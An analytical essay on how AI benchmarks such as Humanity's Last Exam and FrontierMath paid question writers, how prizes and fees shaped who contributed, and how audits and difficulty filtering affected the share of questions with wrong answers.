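Authorship rewards a first accepted question far more than a second. The first makes someone an author, and later ones only move their name up a list of about a thousand. Cash fees don't decline in this way, since Snorkel AI paid as much for a tenth accepted question as for the first. A commissioner that relies on authorship should therefore expect many people to contribute a few questions each. This is roughly what happened with the exam, which has 2.5 public questions per contributor.

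Organisers may also find it hard to keep offering authorship as a reward, though this is an inference from thin evidence. Each new set needs a paper that people want their names on, and the fifth exam of a similar kind is unlikely to attract as much attention as the first. Routine replacements for worn-out questions may not justify a paper at all. A researcher who already appears on one paper with a thousand authors gains less from appearing on another. The credit also arrives late. The *Nature* version came out in January 2026, almost fifteen months after the deadline, and question writers in 2024 could not have counted on it.

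Some evidence suggests, however, that authorship kept some of its appeal for at least a year. After the first release, the organisers reopened the website because researchers were still interested, and received thousands more submissions. The *Nature* paper does not mention a second prize pool for these, and its author list includes people with an accepted question in any version of the set. The Soohak team also still offered authorship as an option in late 2025. It is much less certain whether authorship would attract enough specialists every year without the publicity of a new project.

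### Who bears the risk and who takes part

Humanity's Last Exam averaged $200 per question, close to the roughly $228 per question in Soohak's payment pool. Soohak's lowest reported payment for a question was $36, so contributors who chose money could count on being paid for each accepted question. A writer for Humanity's Last Exam, however, could have a dozen questions accepted and still earn no cash.

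Suppose the organisers had instead paid a flat $200 for each of the 2,500 final questions. A question that had just defeated the models would then have had a 19% chance of earning $200, worth $38 on average. Under the actual rules it had a 3.8% chance of $500 and a 0.4% chance of $5,000, also worth $38 on average. But a writer with ten such questions would have had a 12% chance of earning nothing under the flat fee and a 65% chance under the prizes. (These figures assume that every question has the same chance and that the results are independent. A strong writer would do better under both schemes.)

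The scheme therefore suits people who already have an income, and its contributors were mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. At $50 an hour, an average return of $38 per successful question pays for 46 minutes of work, and failed attempts earned nothing. Ardito fitted the work into his schedule, and none of his first few group-theory questions got past the models. For a freelancer who has to pay rent, the version of Snorkel AI's stumper project that guaranteed $1,000 a week would have been far safer, though its maximum payout was much smaller.

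Prizes reached people whom some piece-rate projects excluded. Contributors came from about 50 countries, while Snorkel AI limited its physics and medical work to the United States. A $500 prize is also worth more where wages are lower. The terms still excluded anyone under sanctions, and winners had to deal with any legal obstacles in their own country.

Ardito also took part because the website let him test questions on five models at once, not all of which he could use for free elsewhere. He thought the competition was fairer than projects that seemed designed to collect as many questions as possible. Earth Anderson, the history student at Arkansas, told her university that she was determined to see history represented. A fee schedule is a poor predictor of whether such people will contribute, because a good cause or a well-designed website might attract them more than a small fee.

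The organisers had limited control over which fields submissions came from. Mathematics makes up 41% of the final set, compared with 11% for biology and medicine, 9% for the humanities and social sciences together, and 4% for engineering. This was partly deliberate, because the organisers wanted to emphasise mathematics. They also banned open-ended questions, which favours mathematics because a calculation suits a short answer better than a historical interpretation does. The figures for the final set alone don't show how much of the imbalance comes from these choices and how much from differences in who submitted questions.

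A uniform prize also covers different amounts of expert time in different fields. Five hundred dollars covers ten hours of a physicist's work at Snorkel AI's advertised earnings of $50 an hour, but about six hours of a physician's at $80. A commissioner paying piece rates can raise the fee in one field until enough specialists apply, as Snorkel AI may have done for physicians. Part of a prize pool could likewise be set aside for each field, but the exam's call included no such division.

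Some subjects don't suit an open call. The exam excluded questions related to virology and to chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber weapons. The WMDP questions on hazardous knowledge came from known specialists, whom a commissioner can vet and hold to a confidentiality agreement.

### What the difficulty test rewards

Paying for questions that models fail encourages writers to find whatever makes models fail, which is only partly difficulty. Ardito started with problems that a good undergraduate could solve, then moved on to material from his master's degree. The basic models failed most of these, but o1 solved them on the first try. He had more success with modular representation theory, the subject of his PhD, using calculations based on little-known theorems. He thought these questions were not necessarily harder than the master's material, only less common. None of his Galois theory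 questions got past the models, although he had expected them to work because similar questions can have very different answers. He attributed this to the large amount of Galois theory in the training data.

A question set built this way partly measures how well models cover rare topics. That is reasonable to measure, since experts do work on rare topics, but a low score doesn't show that a model fails at equally difficult problems in familiar fields. Ardito's evidence is also one person's recollection, and he kept no record of his failed questions.

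One of his two accepted questions came from a different tactic. He noticed that models sometimes reached correct answers through reasoning that made no sense, so he tried to write questions where the obvious guess would be wrong, and succeeded once. That question tests whether a model can do the calculation, and it arguably improves the set. The same tactic could produce trick questions, which the call told writers to avoid.

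Repeated attempts create another problem, because models don't give the same answer every time. If one strong model answers a question correctly 80% of the time and all the weaker models fail it, a writer who tries five trivially different versions has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of finding at least one that the strong model fails. The writer can then submit that version, even though the model would usually answer it correctly.

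The scores at release suggest that chance failures by the filtering models did not supply a large part of the set. GPT-4o and o1, which had both been on the filtering panel, answered 2.7% and 8.0% of the final questions correctly. Those scores should have been much higher if many questions had passed the filter by chance. The organisers attributed the remaining correct answers to randomness in the models and lucky guesses, and chose not to filter the set again.

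A more serious weakness is that a question with a wrong reference answer also passes the filter, and a writer can make that mistake in good faith. In three cases the models found a better answer than the one Ardito had in mind. He noticed, but a less careful writer might have counted these as questions the models got wrong. Reviewers with five minutes would not reliably catch such a mistake, and later audits disputed a sizeable minority of the exam's answers.

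A piece rate has the same weakness if payment depends on a model's failure, as it did for Snorkel AI's stumpers. Large prizes give writers more reason to polish a question, since an acceptable one earns nothing, and give organisers a reason to examine the top entries closely. Both effects are weak for the other 78% of the public set.

### Rewards for errors and for later questions

After the release, the organisers offered rewards to people who found serious errors in the questions. This bug bounty ran until 21 March 2025. Scale AI published detailed terms but no reward amounts. Typos and other minor issues did not count, and when several people reported the same error, the first report had priority. The organisers decided whether a report was valid and how much to pay for it, and they did not guarantee payment even for a severe error. Their own employees, contractors and affiliates could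 not take part, which probably excluded many of the reviewers who already knew the questions. The organisers removed every error they accepted as correctly reported, but Scale AI's announcement does not give the number of rewards or the total paid.

A bounty of this kind pays nothing to someone who solves a question and confirms its answer. People looking for errors therefore have a reason to pick questions that seem wrong at first sight and skip those that would take a long time to solve. A question that nobody reported may be correct, or nobody may have tried to solve it. A fee for each independent solution costs more but produces evidence about every question it covers.

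The organisers plan to update the exam's successor, HLE-Rolling, regularly with corrections and new questions. They want researchers to be able to switch to it once models score about as high on the original as its remaining errors allow. The *Nature* paper announces no prizes for HLE-Rolling. The late contributions became a second private set for future evaluations, and the organisers reviewed each one by hand. Someone would still have to review new questions this way even if their writers asked for no money.

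Other organisers have kept cash as the main incentive but narrowed the subject matter. In one case, mathematicians could earn $7,500 for a single problem that a model could not solve, one and a half times the exam's top prize.

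## Fees for research-level mathematics problems

The $7,500 offer came from Epoch AI, a US nonprofit that studies trends in AI. Epoch was collecting problems for the hardest part of FrontierMath, its set of 350 original mathematics problems. Tiers 1 to 3 contain 300 problems, which range from advanced undergraduate work to research, and Tier 4 adds 50 harder ones. OpenAI commissioned both parts. (FrontierMath is now also Epoch AI's name for a wider programme that includes two collections of unsolved problems.)

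According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, the investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot, and Epoch approached several potential funders before it reached an agreement with OpenAI. More than 60 mathematicians contributed to the version that Besiroglu and colleagues announced in November 2024. At first, about a quarter of the problems were at research level. According to Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, by February 2025 40% were at research level (about 120 problems), 40% at graduate level and 20% at undergraduate level. Any average fee for Tiers 1 to 3 therefore combines fees for problems at very different levels.

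### What Tiers 1 to 3 may have cost

Epoch does not seem to have published what it paid the writers of these 300 problems. The best available figure comes from a commenter on the web forum LessWrong, who had read two of Epoch's job advertisements and reported an advertised rate of $300 to $1,000 per problem, depending on quality. That rate would pay for 6 to 20 hours of work at the $50 an hour that Snorkel AI advertised to physicists.

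The advertisements also offered $200,000 a year for a project lead on a seven-month contract and base pay of $2,000 a month for full-time contributors. The commenter used these rates to estimate that the whole set cost between $400,000 and $2 million, assuming about 1,000 problems. OpenAI commissioned only 300, so the table shows the same calculation for 300 problems, with every other assumption unchanged.

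| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee per problem | $300 | $500 | $1,000 |
| Project lead | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Base pay for contributors | None | $60,000 | $360,000 |
| Overhead | None | 30% | 50% |
| Total for 1,000 problems | $400,000 | $858,000 | $2,190,000 |
| Total for 300 problems | $190,000 | $403,000 | $1,140,000 |
| Cost per problem in a set of 300 | $633 | $1,343 | $3,800 |

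Commissioning 70% fewer problems cuts the total cost by only about half, because the project lead and the base pay cost the same either way. In the low case, the cost per problem rises from $400 to $633.

The corrected range of about $190,000 to $1.1 million is an outsider's estimate and could be wrong in either direction. The high case includes three months of base pay for 60 people, apparently because more than 60 mathematicians contributed. Some of them were professors, who are unlikely to have left their jobs for $2,000 a month. None of the three cases includes the cost of rejected drafts or peer review, though Epoch had other experts review every problem. If a reviewer solved each problem independently in eight hours at $50 an hour, the reviews would add $120,000.

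There is no official figure for what OpenAI paid Epoch AI to make FrontierMath. Epoch's *Funders* lists the commission under work for clients, for which it gives no amounts, although it does give them for most large donations. Epoch aims to charge clients at least as much as industry consultants do and spends any profit on its public research, so OpenAI may have paid more than the set cost to make.

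Epoch's accounts give a loose ceiling on what OpenAI paid. Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report* puts that year's fundraising at $7 million, and its *2025 impact report* (2026) puts the next year's at $10.3 million. Both totals include money from clients. Donations with published amounts for those two years add up to about $14.2 million, which leaves about $3.1 million for OpenAI, all other clients and small donors. The ceiling holds only if the fundraising totals and the published donations assign grants to the same years, and they may not, since some grants probably cover several years. Epoch spent $3 million in 2024 and $5 million in 2025 on all its work, most of which was unrelated to FrontierMath.

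### The $7,500 offer for Tier 4

By April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini model could solve about 20% of the problems in the first three tiers, while the models Epoch started with had solved less than 2%. Epoch therefore began a fourth tier, with problems meant to challenge even academic mathematicians, and offered writers $7,500 for each problem that o4-mini could not solve. Elliot Glazer, the mathematician who ran the project, found progress too slow, so in May 2025 Epoch brought 30 mathematicians to Berkeley, California, for a weekend. Working in groups of six, they found 10 problems that the model could not solve. Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* reported the offer and the meeting.

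In its invitation, Epoch AI offered a travel stipend and expected participants to prepare before the two days, each arriving with a problem based on a technique from their own research. Participants would then strengthen their problems with colleagues from nearby fields, and a panel of judges would assess the results. The judges also assessed problems written earlier in the project and gave an award to the people who wrote the best ones. They considered originality, depth and how long they expected a problem to remain unsolved by AI.

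If all 10 problems earned the full reward, the weekend cost $75,000 in fees, an average of $2,500 per participant. That works out to $1,250 a day, or about $156 an hour for an eight-hour day, three times the rate Snorkel AI advertised to physicists. Counting preparation at home would lower the hourly figure, perhaps by a lot. If each of the 30 participants brought one problem, about one in three earned a reward.

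Ken Ono, a number theorist at the University of Virginia and one of the judges, gave o4-mini a question that he thought specialists would recognise as an open problem suitable for a PhD. The model spent about two minutes on the relevant literature, worked through a simplified version, and reached a correct answer within about ten minutes. Under the terms of the offer, a problem the model solved earned nothing. Ono also works for Epoch as a freelance consultant, so he isn't a disinterested source on how hard the problems were, though his account doesn't flatter the people writing them.

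If Epoch paid $7,500 for each of the 50 problems in Tier 4, the fees came to $375,000, before travel and staff. Nobody has published the actual total. Epoch may have paid some writers on other terms, especially those who contributed before the offer or were on its own staff. It may also have paid for more than 50 problems, if the judges rejected some that had already earned the reward. Many problems had more than one author in practice. According to Epoch, participants designed or improved most of Tier 4 at the meeting, which is compatible with only 10 newly successful problems if participants also revised older drafts. It isn't clear who received the money when one person wrote a problem and another made it hard enough.

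### What the higher fee buys

The reward for a Tier 4 problem was 7.5 to 25 times the advertised fee for the earlier tiers. It was also about twice the highest payment that Soohak reports for a single question, $3,623.

Time explains part of the difference. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* estimates that experts can need weeks to solve one of these problems. At $50 an hour, $7,500 pays for 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks. The writer may need less time, because someone who has spent years on a technique already knows much of the solution. But a writer who succeeds one time in three averages $2,500 per attempt, which pays for 50 hours.

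Few people can write research-level mathematics problems, and those who can usually have salaries. A professor who writes a problem for Epoch gives up research time and doesn't get a publication from it. Epoch therefore had to offer enough to compete with a mathematician's own work, whereas Snorkel AI could recruit from everyone with a master's degree in physics.

The fee also pays for an answer that a computer can check. Research mathematics mostly produces proofs, and checking a proof takes an expert's time. FrontierMath instead requires the model to submit a short Python program that returns the answer, often a whole number or an algebraic expression. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* specifies that the program may run for at most 30 seconds. The writer has to find a question whose answer takes this form but still depends on the difficult mathematics. The chance of guessing the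 answer must also be below 1%, which rules out yes-or-no questions and most small numbers.

This conversion adds work and creates more ways for a problem to fail. A theorem might establish that an object exists, while the problem's answer has to be a single number describing that object. A solver may then find the number by computation or from a pattern in small cases, without proving anything. Reviewers look for such shortcuts, but they can't know every relevant paper. When GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, it appeared to have used a 2011 preprint to avoid much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

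The third factor is secrecy. Like Soohak's contributors, the Tier 4 writers signed a confidentiality agreement. They also had to limit discussion of the problems to Signal, an encrypted messaging app, in case their emails ended up in a model's training data. This slows collaboration.

Secrecy also makes the finished set harder to use. To keep the problems away from the developer of DeepSeek-V3.2, Epoch ran that model through another hosting company. The connection failed so often that Epoch scored the model on a random sample of 100 problems from Tiers 1 to 3 instead of all 290 private ones, which widened the margin of error. Glazer doubted whether keeping FrontierMath private was worth the trouble, because Epoch had to find indirect ways to explain what the models were getting better at.

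No public fee for a research-level set in physics, chemistry or biology seems to compare with the Tier 4 reward. The closest is the roughly $350 per problem in *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox*, which is near the bottom of the range for FrontierMath's first three tiers. Outlier's highest advertised fee was $540. These fees don't show that research-level physics problems are cheap to commission. The *Sandbox* problems start from existing papers, so they need less original work than problems built from a mathematician's own methods, and both $350 and $540 may be too low to attract a professor.

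### Paying people to attempt the problems

A model's score is easier to interpret if we know how well people do on the same problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition* advertised an event in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on 30 March 2025, with a guaranteed $150 per participant and a prize pool of $10,000. About forty people took part, roughly half of them exceptional undergraduates and the rest specialists. They formed eight teams and had four and a half hours for 23 problems from Tiers 1 to 3. They could search the internet and write code but could not use generative AI.

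Epoch later gave the prizes as $1,000, $800 and $400 for the top three teams. These add up to $2,200, so they match the advertised pool only if each member of a winning team received the full amount. With four or five members per team, the prizes would total $8,800 to $11,000. If all forty participants also received their $150, Epoch paid them about $16,000, or roughly $700 per problem, which is more than the minimum advertised fee for writing a problem of this kind.

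According to Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements* (2025), Epoch received a $70,000 grant for the competition and further testing of the set. Payments to participants would account for less than a quarter of that.

The average team solved 19% of the 23 problems, and o4-mini solved 22% (5 problems). Eight problems (35%) were solved by at least one team, including all five that the model solved. With so few problems, the gap between 19% and 22% is too small to mean much. The combined figure of 35% favors the humans, because they had up to eight attempts at each problem and the model had one. But the 19% is probably too low, because no team had specialists in all four of the advanced subjects.

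Epoch also tried to estimate how people would score on all 300 problems. Research-level problems made up 70% of the competition but only 40% of the full set, so Epoch adjusted the scores to match the full set's mix of difficulty. This raised the average team's score to about 30% and the combined score to 52%. But the same adjustment gave o4-mini about 37%, nearly double its measured score of 19% on the full set. The easier problems in the competition may have been unusually easy for their tier. Because the method was so far off for o4-mini, it can't be relied on for people, and Epoch's suggested human score of 30% to 50% has a wide margin of error.

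The time limit was a more basic problem. Teams had four and a half hours for 23 problems, which is about 12 minutes per problem for a team that works together, or close to an hour of one person's time if the members split up. Many FrontierMath problems take a specialist hours or days. The $16,000 could not have bought a measure of what specialists can do with enough time, because the competition measured what talented people can do quickly.

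Though this wasn't the event's purpose, teams also independently confirmed the reference answers to 8 problems, at a cost of about $2,000 each if the total above is right. For the other 15, the results don't show whether the problem was very hard or its reference answer was wrong.

Nobody seems to have run a similar competition for Tier 4. If a specialist needed two full weeks per problem at $50 an hour, one attempt at each of the 48 private problems would cost $192,000, about half the hypothetical bill for writing all 50. Many of those attempts would probably fail, and professors might well refuse to work at that rate.

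### What OpenAI received for its money

Epoch did not name OpenAI as the sponsor when it announced FrontierMath in November 2024. It acknowledged OpenAI's support around the time OpenAI announced, in December, that its o3 model had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, compared with a previous best of 2.0%. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* repeated a claim from LessWrong that the mathematicians who wrote the problems still didn't know about OpenAI's support. They had agreed to keep the problems confidential, and most had reportedly assumed that only Epoch would use them.

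Epoch conceded much of this. Many contributors had been unaware of the arrangement, and Epoch wrote that it should have informed them more systematically. It needed OpenAI's permission to name OpenAI publicly, which it requested before the November announcement and received only shortly before the o3 announcement. But the contract had always allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, so Epoch was responsible for not telling all of them. Uninformed contributors who objected to helping an AI developer lost the chance to refuse or ask for more money.

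Under the terms, OpenAI owns the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3, and Epoch may not share them with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. Epoch may test any model on them and publish the results. As of GPT-5.4's release, OpenAI had the statements of all 290 private problems in these tiers and the solutions to 237. In Tier 4, OpenAI had the statements and solutions of 28 of the 48 private problems, and Epoch withheld those of the other 20.

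Critics worried that OpenAI could train its models on the problems. Tamay Besiroglu, then at Epoch, replied that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to, and several people asked why Epoch hadn't got this in writing. Others pointed out that a developer can gain an advantage without training on the problems. If it can test every experimental version of a model on a hard, private set, it can see which research ideas improve the score, while its competitors have to wait for Epoch to test a finished model. OpenAI's staff denied using FrontierMath to guide the development of o3.

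The withheld solutions allow a partial test of whether having the solutions raised OpenAI's scores. On Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55% of the rest. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. For Tiers 1 to 3, the standard error of the 10-point difference is about 7.5 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a 5-point disadvantage to a 25-point advantage. These results are weak evidence against cheating with stored answers. The test can't detect an advantage from knowing the questions, because OpenAI has the statements of every problem in those tiers, or from better research choices, which would raise the scores on both groups of problems.

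OpenAI measured the 25.2% for o3 without Epoch. Epoch later suggested that OpenAI's scores might differ from its own because OpenAI used more computing power, better supporting software or a different selection of problems, among other reasons.

Other developers have to go through Epoch. xAI paid Epoch to test Grok 4 and supplied computing credits. Epoch kept the right to publish its findings, and Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4. Google DeepMind was a client for the test in *AI co-mathematician* (2026), a paper about a system that helps mathematicians with research. Epoch's staff entered the problems and collected the answers themselves, and the developers could not see either. The system solved 23 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems. This kind of test protects the question set, but the developer gets a single result rather than a set it can use every day.

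OpenAI thus paid for both a public test that anyone can read about and a private research tool. An academic funder gets only the public test, so FrontierMath's fees may be a poor guide to what a university or government would pay. Mathematicians might also ask for more money when they know that a developer will own their work. Epoch stated OpenAI's funding and access in its invitation to the Berkeley meeting for Tier 4, and 30 mathematicians still came, but the reward was also far higher by then.

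OpenAI has continued to pay for work on FrontierMath. Epoch's client list for 2026 includes an audit of the set's data for OpenAI. In June 2026, Epoch corrected 135 problems across the four tiers and removed another 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

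## Wrong answers and the cost of a sound question

Those 147 faulty problems made up 42% of FrontierMath's original 350. A commissioner usually pays as much for a faulty question as for a sound one, and finds out which is which later, if at all. If each question costs *C* and a share *e* of them is faulty, the price of a sound question is

C/(1 − e).

The cost of each sound question rises faster than the error rate. A 5% error rate adds about 5% to that cost, a 42% rate adds 72%, and a 67% rate triples it. In Tier 4, 19 of the 50 problems were faulty. If Epoch paid $7,500 for each of the 50, it paid about $12,100 for each sound one.

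Even this understates the damage, because the faulty questions stay mixed in with the sound ones. If a fifth of the reference answers are wrong, a perfect model scores about 80%. A weaker model that fails a fifth of the questions in a flawless set gets the same score, so nobody can tell the two models apart by score alone.

### How Epoch found the errors in FrontierMath

In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI assumed that 10% of the problems had errors. This was meant to be cautious, since it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%. On that assumption, it concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably out of reach for the models of the time. But 42% of the set turned out to have faults, so many of those problems may have looked hard only because they were broken.

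Ordinary testing revealed a few errors. *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems while evaluating GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026. For one problem, the grading program was wrong, so Epoch only had to re-mark the old answers, and five versions of OpenAI's models gained a point. The other problem was misstated, so Epoch had to rerun every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, and only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved the corrected problem. Epoch also found a wording mistake in one of its public sample problems. Several models had correctly answered the problem as written but received no credit.

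On 11 May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that a systematic, AI-assisted review that spring had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid but wanted a thorough human review before it released new scores. A month later, it had corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1 to 3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4. It removed 14% of the hardest tier but less than 2% of the rest, perhaps because research-level problems are harder to repair.

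Epoch AI does not seem to have published how many corrections changed a reference answer and how many changed the wording or the grading program. Its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), describes the errors only as small but critical. A commentary, *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, plausibly attributes many of them to lost signs, off-by-one counts, and mistakes in turning a correct answer into code, but it offers no evidence.

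Tier 4 scores from before and after the corrections give a rough estimate of how many corrections changed a result. Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician had solved 23 of the 48 private problems. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy article that relies on a secondary leaderboard, gives the system's score on the corrected set as about 75.6%, which matches 31 of the 41 remaining private problems. Removing seven problems could have raised the score to at most 23 out of 41, or 56%, so the system must have gained at least eight more problems. Unless it also improved on problems that had no fault, at least eight of the twelve corrections turned a failure into a success.

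Epoch AI found that every model's score rose after the corrections, while the ranking of models stayed similar. The faulty set could still show which models were better, but it understated how good they were. GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 50% on the uncorrected Tiers 1 to 3, according to Epoch. If a third of those problems were impossible to get right, it had solved about 75% of the others.

Nor does Epoch seem to have published what the audit cost, but it is possible to work out how much an audit is worth. Let *a* be the audit's cost per original question and *d* the share of questions that it removes. If the audit repairs all the other faults, each sound question costs (C + a)/(1 − d). That is cheaper than leaving the set alone as long as

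a < C(e − d)/(1 − e).

For Tiers 1 to 3, an audit would have been worth up to 72% of the original cost. That is about $450 to $2,700 per problem, based on the outsider's estimate of $633 to $3,800 after adjustment to 300 problems. Even $450 would pay for nine hours of an expert's time at $50 an hour.

### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

FrontierMath is mostly private, so only Epoch and OpenAI could audit it properly, but anyone can check the public questions in Humanity's Last Exam. In July 2025, news spread of an audit by FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific papers. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), FutureHouse examined 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with the help of its agent Crow and independent specialists.

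FutureHouse estimated that 29% (±3.7 percentage points) of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam directly conflicted with peer-reviewed research. The literature supported about half of the answers, and the remaining fifth depended on interpretation. FutureHouse blamed the incentive to write questions that models fail. It also released a smaller vetted set, HLE Bio/Chem Gold, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

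An answer that conflicts with a published paper isn't necessarily wrong, because papers contain mistakes too. Even simple facts can be hard to settle. The discussion under *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, a forum post about the audit, includes the claim that nobody has ever found a snakefly in New Zealand. But according to an encyclopedia of insects cited in the same discussion, people introduced snakeflies there around 1900, without lasting success.

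The organisers, Phan and colleagues, answered in a revised version of their paper. They had run two audits before release, each on a different sample of 300 questions. Experts from US research universities reviewed the questions, and the original writers could reply to any objection. The first audit found that certain kinds of question tended to be imprecise, such as open-ended ones and those that relied on rounded numbers. The organisers removed or revised similar questions across the set, then used the second audit to estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4%.

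A review conducted in response to FutureHouse sampled questions from biology, chemistry and health and found that about 18% were faulty. If a single dissenting expert were enough to count a question as faulty, the rate would rise to 25%, close to FutureHouse's 29%. Much of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come from the rule for counting a fault.

Phan and colleagues gave several reasons for preferring their stricter rule. In some cases, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled a question the others had doubted. That is a good reason to use more than one reviewer. They also noted that some questions draw on a contributor's own experiments, which outsiders can't easily verify. This is a weaker defence, because a commissioner can't establish that such a question is sound either. Finally, they noted that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible of the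 given options. Unless the wording makes that clear, a model can be marked wrong for reasonably objecting to all of them.

After release, the organisers ran the bug bounty and hired students from top US universities to solve a sample of the questions in full, but errors remained. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of how well AI monitors judge physics solutions, closely reviewed 99 physics questions from the exam and found 16 with an incorrect or unphysical reference answer. The review excluded multiple-choice questions and those that only tested recall, so the rate may not hold for the exam's physics questions in general.

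The largest revision so far came from the Chinese company Alibaba in February 2026. Zhai, Wang and colleagues examined all 2,500 public questions in *HLE-Verified* (2026). Outside specialists judged each question, its answer and its worked solution, and several AI models made up to eight attempts at it. Alibaba's own experts then made the decision. For faulty questions that seemed repairable, two independent teams each proposed a correction, and the internal experts chose between them or combined them.

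Only 668 questions passed unchanged. The team revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Not all of these remaining questions, 73% of the exam, were wrong. Some of the revisions fixed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect a model's score, and many of the uncertain questions come from fields where the team did not attempt repairs.

The scores give a better estimate of the share of questions revised. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38 percentage points on the text-only questions whose wording or answer the team had changed, and by about 10 points on the full text-only set. If the revised questions account for the whole increase, they make up 10/38 of the set, or about 26%. The same calculation gives 24% to 29% for the other six models with published results. These estimates still include corrections to notation that may not have misled anyone, and leave out any errors among the uncertain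 questions.

Two of the corrections show how different these faults can be. A chemistry question gave incorrect molecular masses, so no answer could satisfy all its conditions. A computer science question covered speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it. The writer asked at what rate a model would accept its own drafts, and gave "less than 1" as the answer because of small rounding differences in the hardware. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 1, the theoretical value. An engineer could defend the original answer, so the question was arguably ambiguous rather than plainly wrong.

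The table applies each audit's rate to the $200 that the exam's prize pool paid per public question. The resulting prices are calculations that assume each rate holds for the entire set.

| Audit | Questions examined | What counted as a fault | Rate | Prize money per sound question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues, before release | Second sample of 300 | Experts disagreed with the answer | 15.4% | $236 |
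| FutureHouse | 321 in chemistry and biology | Published research contradicted the answer | 29% | $282 |
| Phan and colleagues, follow-up | Sample from biology, chemistry and health | Experts disagreed with the answer | About 18% | $244 |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 (rate for text-only questions) | The team changed the question or answer | About 26% | $270 |
| *The Answer Is Not the Argument* | 99 in physics | The answer was incorrect or unphysical | 16% | $239 |

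The error rate also varies by field. Among the questions that did not pass unchanged, Zhai and colleagues found wrong answers in 37% in mathematics and 38% in biology and medicine. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they could not settle about two thirds to three quarters of the answers. A commissioner in those fields may pay for an audit and still not know how many of its questions are sound.

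### How the difficulty filter concentrates errors

Even careful specialists can produce error rates like these. Questions with wrong reference answers pass the difficulty filter, so their share of the set grows as models improve and fewer sound questions pass.

Let *q* be the share of drafts with a wrong reference answer and *p* the share of sound drafts that the models solve. The share of wrong answers among the surviving questions is

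e = q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − p)).

Suppose that 2% of drafts have wrong answers and models solve 95% of the sound ones. Out of 10,000 drafts, 200 have wrong answers, and all of them are kept. Of the 9,800 sound drafts, 490 are kept. The set then has 690 questions, and 29% of them have wrong answers. If models solve 99% of the sound drafts, only 98 of these are kept, and the share with wrong answers rises to 67%, even though the writers were just as careful.

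Suppose an expert checks each surviving question, catches 80% of the wrong answers and never rejects a sound question. In the 95% case, 40 wrong answers remain among 530 questions, or about 8%. In the 99% case, 40 remain among 138, or about 29%. A second independent check in the 99% case would reduce the wrong answers from 40 to 8, or about 8% of the remaining questions.

| Illustrative case, 10,000 drafts | Models solve 95% of sound drafts | Models solve 99% of sound drafts |
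|---|---|---|
| Sound questions after the filter | 490 | 98 |
| Wrong answers after the filter | 200 (29%) | 200 (67%) |
| Wrong answers after one check | 40 (8%) | 40 (29%) |
| Wrong answers after two checks | 8 (2%) | 8 (8%) |

Reaching an error rate of 8% takes 690 checks in the 95% case, or 1.4 per sound question. The 99% case takes 298 first checks and 138 second checks, or 4.4 per sound question. If each check is a full independent solution that takes four hours at $50 an hour, checking costs about $280 per sound question in the 95% case and $890 in the 99% case. A quick read-through at Snorkel AI's $10 would be far cheaper, but it probably wouldn't catch 80% of the errors.

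Real error rates look consistent with this mechanism. In Humanity's Last Exam, about 19% of the attempts got past the models. If reviewers had caught no errors, wrong answers in just 3% to 5% of the attempts could have produced the 15% to 29% error rates that the audits found. OpenAI found a similar pattern in a coding benchmark, where many of the tasks that models kept failing had tests that rejected correct solutions.

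The revised questions provide more direct evidence. If the filter lets in ordinary questions with wrong answers, models should do well on them once the answers are corrected. GPT-5.2 solved 14% of the revised questions before the corrections and 52% afterwards, compared with 43% of the whole corrected set. All seven models did better on the revised questions than on the whole corrected set. But Zhai and colleagues used models to help find and repair errors, which may have biased the revisions towards questions that models can solve.

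The calculation assumes that a wrong reference answer always counts as a failure for the model. In practice, a model sometimes makes the same mistake as the writer, for example when both rely on a common misconception, and the filter then removes the faulty question. If that happened to half of the wrong drafts, the error rate in the 95% case would fall from 29% to 17%. A model is less likely to repeat an unusual slip, such as a lost sign in a long derivation.

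It also assumes that checkers err independently. Two experts who read the same worked solution may well overlook the same gap in it. If the second checker caught only half of what the first had missed, the error rate in the 99% case would be 17% instead of 8%. If the second caught nothing new, the rate would stay at 29%. Experts who solve the question without seeing the writer's solution are more likely to make different mistakes, but this costs much more.

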